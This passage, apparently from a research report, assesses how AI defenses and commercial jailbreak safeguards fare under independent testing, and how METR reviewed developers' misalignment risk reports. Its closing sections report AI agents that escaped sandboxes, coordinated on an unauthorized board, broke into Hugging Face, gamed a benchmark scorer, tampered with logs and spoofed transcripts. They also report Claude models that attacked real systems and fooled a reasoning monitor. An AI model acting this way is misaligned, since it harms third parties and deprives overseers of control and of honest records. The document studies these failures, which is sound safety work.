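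A more realistic concern is that the defenses that can be tested differ from the rest. The benchmark's builders tried to run the code for all 211 papers, spending a few hours on each, and could reproduce only 46. They stress that this doesn't suggest errors in the papers, since the usual obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions. But an outsider would struggle even to begin testing most published defenses. Designers who keep their code in working order may also test more carefully, in which case the untested defenses would be worse than the tested ones. There could also be a bias in the opposite direction, because attackers who prefer easy targets would leave the better defenses untested.

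The denominator also depends heavily on what counts as a separate defense. The researchers left out dozens of variants of adversarial training because they thought an attack on one would probably work on the others. Croce and Hein kept many such variants, which lowered the failure rate they found because adversarial training mostly holds up.

### What AI agents can break

If AI agents could retest defenses cheaply, the untested majority would shrink quickly. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how close they are. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must write an attack that works within the usual limits. The agent succeeds if its attack cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on ordinary images. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from the 46 reproducible papers, plus 24 simplified versions of published defenses, written as exercises for students.

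In the first results, from early 2025, the best agent on real code broke 11 of the 51 implementations. Most of its failures came early in the process:

| Stage reached | Implementations |
|---|---|
| Runs the defense correctly on an image | 31 of 51 |
| Obtains a slope to follow | 22 of 51 |
| Makes a one-step attack work | 13 of 51 |
| Makes a many-step attack work | 11 of 51 |

No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. The models' failures are therefore not evidence of how robust the defenses are.

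*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025), the conference version of the same work, has the newest published figures. It reports that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the student exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real implementations. Those models are now well over a year old, so 37% is best read as a minimum for what agents can do today.

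The 37% figure is better evidence about the base rate than the other figures in one respect, because nobody chose these defenses for looking weak. However, it doesn't measure how often defenses fall short of their designers' claims. A defense whose designers correctly claimed 40% robust accuracy could count as broken here, while one that fell from 70% to 50% might not.

AI agents have also improved attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), they designed new algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The new algorithms succeeded 100% of the time against a large version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 56% for the best older method. The paper argues that no claim of robustness is credible unless the defense can survive this kind of automated research.

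*AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to keep improving planted texts. It compares the results with those of earlier adaptive attacks that had the same number of tries.

| Defense | Best earlier attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 5.1% | 7.7% |

Against the older attacks, DataFilter seemed about as good as Progent. The better attack succeeded nearly six times as often against DataFilter, while Progent, which restricts what the agent may do, still blocked most attempts. A single failure rate for all language-model defenses would hide that difference. The figures also depend heavily on the test. PIGuard let through 28% of attacks in this test but 71% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

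### A comparison with privacy defenses

Privacy research offers a check from outside the study of manipulated inputs. Models can memorize parts of their training data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether that data included a particular record. For a hospital's model, a correct guess could reveal that a person was a patient there. One defense, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can influence training and adds random noise. With enough noise, it provides a mathematical privacy guarantee, but the noise makes the model less accurate. Many researchers have therefore proposed defenses without a guarantee, relying on tests to show that they work.

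In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) retested five privacy defenses. They adapted the attack to each defense and measured the leak for the most vulnerable records, whereas earlier tests had averaged over all records. The leaks were about ten times as large as a standard test indicated.

An extreme example shows why the average is misleading. A "defense" could publish whether one person's record was in the training data and reveal nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, the attacker's rate of correct identifications would exceed the rate of false alarms by at most 0.002 percentage points. The defense would pass easily, even though it gives that person no privacy.

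Aerni and colleagues also compared the five defenses with a well-tuned version of DP-SGD that had similar accuracy. This version used so little noise that its mathematical guarantee was meaningless, but it still protected the records better than any of the five. The designers had compared their defenses only with much less accurate versions of DP-SGD. The designers of the image defenses that did no better than the classifier underneath had likewise skipped the comparison that would have exposed the problem.

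Five failures out of five are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 55%, by the same one-in-twenty calculation as before. The check also isn't fully independent, since Tramèr worked on two of the pooled studies. It therefore adds little precision to the estimate, but it is useful because it shows that weak and unadapted tests mislead designers even when the attacker isn't trying to make the model misbehave. Nasr and colleagues cite similar findings for methods meant to protect training data from tampering and methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

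### Ranges for each kind of defense

No single base rate fits all of this evidence, but choosing a definition of failure and a reference class narrows the estimate. The ranges below are judgments rather than calculated intervals, and they allow for small samples, selection and dependence.

| Reference class | Any shortfall | Over 10 points | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image defenses with a new mechanism and no proof, under tailored attack | 90–100% | 60–90% | 40–75% |
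| Adversarial training and similar classifiers, under the standard test | 90–100% | 15–40% | 5–20% |
| Language-model defenses that rely on a model to recognize or resist attacks, under adaptive attack | 90–100% | 75–95% | 40–80% |

For new image defenses, the middle column is based on the 2018 conference set, the thirteen defenses from 2020 and the nine test-time defenses. Treating every circumvention as a material shortfall gives 25 failures in 31, or 81%, and the range extends further down than up because of possible selection bias. The evidence on collapse is less clear. Six of the nine conference defenses failed completely, five of the ten detectors gave no added protection, and five of the nine test-time defenses did no better than the classifier without them. Tramèr and colleagues also write that most of the thirteen defenses they tested added no robustness.

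The second row's range for material shortfalls is close to the interval calculated for 13 of 49. Only four of the 46 individually listed models fell below 1% accuracy. A tailored attack would probably raise both figures, as it did for k-winners-take-all.

The language-model row starts from 18 different defenses, all of which failed. If they were a random sample, a true rate below 85% would be unlikely. The range extends below that because the teams chose which defenses to test and some of the 2026 retests found smaller effects. For collapse, the attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of the twelve defenses. But on sturdier models, or when attackers had fewer tries, some of the same defenses still stopped a good share of attacks.

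The table leaves out defenses backed by proofs, because a correct proof can't fail within its threat model, and designs that restrict what an agent can do, because they have had too few outside tests to support a rate. It covers only defenses tested one at a time, whereas companies usually combine several in a product.

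## Deployed safeguards tested from outside

An attacker who targets a commercial chatbot has to get past all of its safeguards at once. Most outside tests concern a user who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Testers have broken the safeguards of nearly every product they tried, in anywhere from minutes to hours. How long a break took is more useful to a reader than a list of breaks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

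Anthropic's best-documented claim concerns Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen both requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"), has a language model generate many examples of each, and trains the filters on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports two tests. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In the second, the team tested a more permissive version with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them.

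Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to get past its filters and obtain answers to eight forbidden questions. Of 339 participants, four got all eight answers, one of them with a single universal jailbreak. The earlier 4.4% was measured correctly, but only against a fixed set of attacks, and participants found weaknesses those attacks had missed. Anthropic estimated that participants spent 3,700 hours in total, or about 900 hours of combined effort per success. That figure indicates the filters' strength better than either the 4.4% or the fact that somebody broke them.

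In January 2026 Anthropic described a version of its safeguard that uses less compute and judges each answer together with the preceding conversation. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking it, and no attack drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model would give. Anthropic organized the test, so the result is self-reported.

In GPT-5's 2025 system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had found several ways past the model's trained refusals. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the resulting answers in most cases, but one jailbreak evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI said it was fixing that jailbreak, and that anyone developing it in practice would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, also tested GPT-5 with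 OpenAI. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI found the safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse stronger than those of the earlier model o3. Both findings can be true, since safeguards can improve a lot and still be possible to bypass.

CyberScoop reported that government testers working with Anthropic found a universal jailbreak that evaded standard detection tools, leading Anthropic to restructure its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks that worked against two of the best-defended systems.

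### A covert test of four chatbots

In all of these tests, the company knew someone was testing its system. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, instead posed as ordinary subscribers and tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO published the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The investigators randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. They tested each chatbot only once and did not disclose which one produced which plan, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), so nobody can use the results to rank the companies.

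*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an investigation of four chatbots. The investigators began with prewritten prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources. These failed against all four chatbots, so a tester who stopped there would have reported that every chatbot passed. The investigators then adapted common bypass techniques to each chatbot's replies. They had set a limit of 24 working hours per chatbot, but all four produced a plan in under 12.

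Every chatbot did refuse requests, remove text or trigger some other restriction during the test. One company suspended the investigators' account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors had caused the deletions. A suspension can stop an attacker from coming back for more help, but the attacker can still use a plan the chatbot has already provided.

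GAO checked the plans by visiting locations and consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander. It called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, which is a weaker standard than showing that the attack would succeed. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the plans contained mistakes. In one, roads were in the wrong place, and in another, high walls would have hidden the targets. The information was not new, but GAO was concerned that the chatbots assembled it in hours, when doing so might otherwise take weeks or months.

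OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is a pass rate of 99%. GAO judged the same conversations by what an attacker could learn from them. The two judgments are compatible, because an attacker needs only one complete plan, whatever share of the replies was acceptable. Three bad replies might supply the missing pieces, or many individually acceptable replies might add up to a plan.

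Anthropic replied that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, though it said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also said it designs its safeguards assuming that any single one can fail. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it applies separate moderation policies to paying customers in the United States. GAO's investigators had paid for a Grok subscription, as a real attacker could, so they may have faced different safeguards than free users do.

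The table sets the developers' statements beside the outside results for the same systems.

| System | Developer's account | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with Constitutional Classifiers, February 2025 | 4.4% of computer-generated jailbreaks got through | Four of 339 people got all eight answers, one with a universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Several layers of safeguards, and a fix under way for one jailbreak that passed them all | AISI found that jailbreak; FAR.AI found the safeguards stronger than o3's |
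| ChatGPT, spring 2026 | 3 of 325 responses fell short of policy | Viable attack plan in under 12 hours |
| Claude, spring 2026 | Any single protection can fail, so Anthropic uses several | Viable attack plan in under 12 hours |
| Gemini, spring 2026 | GAO tested earlier models, and Google keeps improving them | Viable attack plan in under 12 hours |
| Grok, spring 2026 | SpaceXAI works to improve safety with each release | Viable attack plan in under 12 hours |

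None of the outside results strictly refutes the developer's statement next to it. Most of these statements don't specify a level of protection that an outsider could test, so readers can't calculate how far the products fall short of their claims, as they can for research defenses. Readers need a different measure of how strong the safeguards are.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards of leading companies' models for longer than most outsiders. By late 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The jailbroken models gave forbidden information nearly as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

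Every system in AISI's record has been broken at least once, so knowing that a system has been broken doesn't help a reader choose between two products or tell whether safeguards are improving.

AISI's experts took much longer to break some systems than others. In two tests on models released six months apart, they looked for a universal jailbreak that would work on requests about biological misuse. They broke the first model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

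Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools, because any safe can be opened eventually. A buyer can then choose one that will hold until a guard arrives. Delay also helps an AI company, because an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts gives the company's monitoring more chances to detect the attack.

The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours compares two models on one kind of request, so it does not show a general trend. Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended areas. AISI found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse, sometimes from the same model. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Models with downloadable weights were especially hard to protect, because users can disable the filters and easily remove the trained refusals.

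More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the models in a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that does this work, attributes the improvements to engineering investment, not to more intelligent models (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). Readers can therefore infer little about a new model's safeguards from a developer's evidence that it is smarter.

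### A price for each model

Expert time is expensive to measure and depends on the expert. FAR.AI tried to make the measure repeatable in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). The team broke known jailbreaks into basic components and wrote a program to recombine them into a very large number of new attacks. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions.

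FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. For each model, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its program would have to spend to find such a jailbreak.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
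| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 to cover every domain, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

Some of the successful jailbreaks used components that a person could find on public forums in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models and none for the two stronger ones.

The $14,000 is a different kind of number from the $58. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $2 to test each candidate attack. If one candidate in 29 is a universal jailbreak, an attacker will spend $58 on average to find one. Now suppose that 21,000 candidates fail against another model. If more than one candidate in 7,000 worked, a search that long would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one:

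1 − (1 − 1/7,000)²¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The tester can then say with reasonable confidence that finding a jailbreak costs more than $14,000 on average. A tester who stopped after 2,100 failures on the same model could have said only that it costs more than $1,400. When nobody finds a jailbreak, the published cost depends on how long the testers searched, and the true cost may be far higher.

The cost may also be lower for someone who searches differently. FAR.AI's main figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and on some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. AISI's seven hours of expert work would cost about $1,400 at an assumed rate of $200 an hour. That work was on a different, older model, so the two figures don't conflict, but hiring a skilled person can cost less than running a long automated search. But FAR.AI's price leaves out the work of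 building the program, which an attacker would have to repeat.

Even so, this is among the strongest outside evidence in favor of any company's safeguards. The same method broke two models for less than $300 but failed against the other two, so the failure can't be explained by a useless attack. Early tests of language-model defenses often lacked such a comparison. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on attacks of this kind for a decade, was rather pessimistic about defenses against misuse until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

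Four models are too few to support a base rate. If being broken for under $300 counts as failure, two of the four failed, and the method used earlier for research defenses gives a 95% interval of 15% to 85% for the failure rate. The threshold matters as much as it did for image classifiers. At $50, only Grok 4.5 would fail, in the cyber domain, while at a threshold well above $14,000, all four models might fail.

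FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the prices. It lists attacks that a leading model should withstand, all of which other developers' deployed defenses already stop. If a model fails, it has a weakness that its developer could have fixed with known methods. Passing shows only that a model meets this minimum, and FAR.AI says its results do not certify anything as secure.

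### The cheapest model available

Few attackers care which company's model helps them. Someone Claude refuses can try Grok, so getting dangerous help is only as hard as getting past the weakest safeguards on any model that can provide it.

In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. When Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent it harmful requests directly, it refused every one. They then tried three attacks that took little expertise:

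| Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100% |
| 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The 15-minute attack was a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for the previous version of the model, and it worked without any changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The 15 minutes covered only reusing a jailbreak that someone had already found. An expert might take a day to find a universal jailbreak, but once anyone publishes it, a stranger might need only a few minutes to copy it. Breaking the system can become harder again if the developer fixes the weakness. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. No developer can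 fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

A weak safeguard matters less on a weaker model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI). On that estimate, strong safeguards on the leading models would keep a new dangerous ability away from most attackers for about eight months, until an open model with weak safeguards caught up. AISI calls this kind of delay an adaptation buffer, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare. The buffer depends on every leading developer having strong safeguards, and FAR.AI's prices for Grok and Gemini show that not all of them did in July 2026.

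### Counting attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public jailbreaking competitions, measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models than FAR.AI's leaderboard, including some released in November 2026. The last column below shows how many attempts an attacker would need for an even chance of at least one success on chemical weapons, assuming the attempts are independent.

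| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Attempts for an even chance (chemical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12 |

The attacks broke through all three models' safeguards, in few attempts for an automated method. But each success was on a single request. A universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, is much harder to find, so these rates don't contradict FAR.AI's failure to find one for an earlier OpenAI model.

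Gray Swan's competition in late November 2026 drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages. They broke all 24 ranked models, with success rates ranging from 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A yes-or-no record would not show this 38-fold difference. At these rates, an attacker would need 231 attempts for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra, and six for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

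Attempts aren't really independent, and participants differ in skill. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The average rate of 2.8% is therefore too high for a typical participant, who never succeeded, and too low for those who found something that worked and reused it.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another public measure, the Safety Index, on December 1. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The score also depends on how often a model answers harmless requests on similar subjects, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Cost to break has no such correction, so a developer could raise it simply by refusing more, as Anthropic's first version of Constitutional Classifiers did.

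The index is less informative about determined attackers. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks later. It also tests open and closed models differently. Closed models keep whatever safeguards their developers' services apply, while the testers run open models on their own machines without filters. This is realistic, because an attacker would do the same, but a gap between an open model and a closed one may come from the filters rather than the models.

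### Why the figures don't line up

Each of these testers chose a different attacker, a different definition of a break and a different unit.

| Test | Attacker | What counts as a break | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Experts | A reusable jailbreak that gives accurate answers | 10 minutes to over 7 hours |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | A program that recombines known techniques | Works on over three quarters of requests in a domain | $24 to over $14,000 |
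| GAO | Investigators posing as ordinary users | A viable attack plan | Under 12 hours for all four |
| Gray Swan's competition | Members of the public | A success on one request | 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts |

Even the definition of "universal jailbreak" varies. A jailbreak that worked on seven of the eight questions in Anthropic's public challenge would not have completed it, but FAR.AI would count one that worked on seven requests in eight as universal. Davies defines the term as a method for getting accurate help with a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, so a jailbreak that worked on most requests but produced garbled answers might not qualify (Davies).

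GAO got an attack plan from Claude and ChatGPT in under 12 hours each, but a few months later FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company's model. Several differences could explain the contrasting results. The companies had released newer models between the two tests. GAO's investigators improvised in conversation, while FAR.AI used a program. GAO also needed only one plan for one scenario, which an attacker can get without a jailbreak that works on anything else. Nobody can tell which difference mattered most without a test that varies one at a time.

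Testers disagree more sharply about DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The cloud company Ubicloud ran published benchmarks on the model and gave it 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, while FAR.AI's attacks succeeded almost every time. Ubicloud's test used two well-known attack methods, and the other three models it tested scored between 99.5 and 100. Scores that close to the maximum suggest that the attacks were too weak to separate strong safeguards from weak ones. FAR.AI's result deserves more weight when the concern is determined attackers, because a working jailbreak is direct proof of a weakness. For harmful requests made without a jailbreak, FAR.AI found that the model refused them all, while Ubicloud gave it only 84.4, probably because the two testers used different requests.

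Some measures can even rank models in the wrong order. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, compares a system's ordinary safety score with its score under publicly known jailbreaks and calls the difference the Resilience Gap (*jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper*). The gap is useful for showing how much an attack reduces a system's safety, but it doesn't show how safe the system is overall. If one model answers safely 99% of the time normally and 79% under attack, and another does so 70% and 60% of the time, the second has half the gap but is less safe in both conditions.

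Still, two outside tests ranked Google's safeguards below OpenAI's. FAR.AI's program broke Google's model cheaply and failed against OpenAI's, and in Gray Swan's tests of newer models, attacks also succeed more often against Google's. Because the two methods are so different, the shared ranking is more believable than either set of numbers. It applies only to the versions tested, because a company can strengthen or relax its safeguards with every release.

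Developers have begun to look for a common scale for rating jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading them by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The proposal resembles the system that security teams use to rate software flaws. It would distinguish a jailbreak that produces one rude answer from one that can be reused to get weapons advice, which a simple count does not. But it grades only jailbreaks that somebody has already found, so a buyer would still need to know how hard the testers looked.

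## Outside reviews of developers' other safety claims

Jailbreak tests measure what a model does when a user tries to make it misbehave. Developers also make claims about how their models act when nobody is trying to do this, for instance that a model won't secretly sabotage its developer's work. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues goals or takes actions that its developers did not intend. To check a claim that a model won't behave this way, an outsider usually has to read the developer's evidence and judge whether it supports the conclusion, because a few hours of prompting can't settle the question. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates leading AI models, has done most of the published reviews of this kind.

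So far METR has mostly accepted developers' conclusions about risk but has found serious faults in the supporting arguments. Claims about the retested defenses held up less well, because the main reported figure usually fell on retesting.

### Low risk, for different reasons

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models up to July 15. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with a chain of claims. Three of them carry much of the argument:

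- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behavior, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards such as monitoring would probably stop much of the harm that a misaligned model attempted.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

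Even when both sides agree on the risk, their reasons matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is misaligned, is capable of causing one, and gets past the safeguards.

| | Developer's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a misaligned model is capable enough | 20% | 1% |
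| Chance that the safeguards then fail | 25% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Overall risk for a later model that is certainly capable enough | 0.25% | 5% |

The two agree about the current model, but their estimates for the later one differ by a factor of 20. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, while good alignment training or monitoring might continue to work. METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 therefore provides little reassurance about their successors.

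Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. By April 2026, a METR staff member had also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its work.

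The October review was fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but could not check its facts against Anthropic's data. Anthropic could also redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

### Four more reviews of Anthropic's reports

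METR's series began a year earlier with a practice run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and agreed. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. In this respect, the 2025 reviewers had more information than the October 2026 reviewers.

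The next report covered sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026 the main disagreement was over how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model. Anthropic had sent METR a revised report by then, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the old and new versions.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even though Anthropic had supplied additional non-public evidence. METR did not conclude that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards.

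The research and development section of the August report received the closest inspection. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had the private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the capability level at which the company's policy calls for more caution.

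Part of the dispute was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

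The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but it left out most of the uncertainty. Speedups of 1.2 and 1.97 are both less than 2, and a reader worried about AI research accelerating would want to know which was closer to the truth. As with the monitoring, the public version was more reassuring than the private one.

Readers also have to take much of METR's evidence on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the important redactions as far as METR could without revealing their contents, and notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

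### Two explanations of a break-in

Incidents are easier to check than forecasts of risk because investigators can examine what happened. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. The Decoder reported that, by OpenAI's account, the models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

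Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they worked unpaid. They confirmed the break-in but found a larger operation behind it. About 1,200 agents, each meant to be confined to its own sandbox, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

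The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the benchmark, ExploitGym. They then spent days working together on how to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They seemed to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked, more than to steal an answer key.

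Securing the answer key better would stop an agent that only tries to get the answers, but it would do much less to stop agents that study the scorer and try to alter the records, since those agents could also corrupt the evidence the developer uses to judge them. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, meaning that they did not faithfully record what the agents had done.

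Even if all three investigators had worked on all six days, each would have had to read nearly 3,900 messages a day to get through the board. They focused mostly on July 7 to 13, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. According to the opening of METR's report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report notes every OpenAI redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The finding about motive is an interpretation of agents' messages and reasoning, so it is less certain than the finding that the board existed.

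### Anthropic corrects its own account

Anthropic published a similar disclosure on July 30, shortly after OpenAI's. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated.

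According to a critic whose complaints appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic repeated this explanation in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company could have handled the matter better.

In September Anthropic withdrew the explanation. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Anthropic's researchers had rerun the model from various points in the transcript of this case, editing what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model still carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous.

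They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, and that it was reckless about the consequences. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognized that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the exercise allowed it.

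The September report is candid about several other failures:

- Pre-release audits had not warned Anthropic of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.
- In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.
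- A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. Other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behavior reliably.

Anthropic's first search for incidents was incomplete too. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set that also had internet access. It found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident there. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Preparing for an outside investigation had exposed the gap before METR published anything about these incidents.

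All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, but METR has not yet reported. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the more reassuring parts, such as the finding that the models neither hid evidence nor pursued goals beyond their task.

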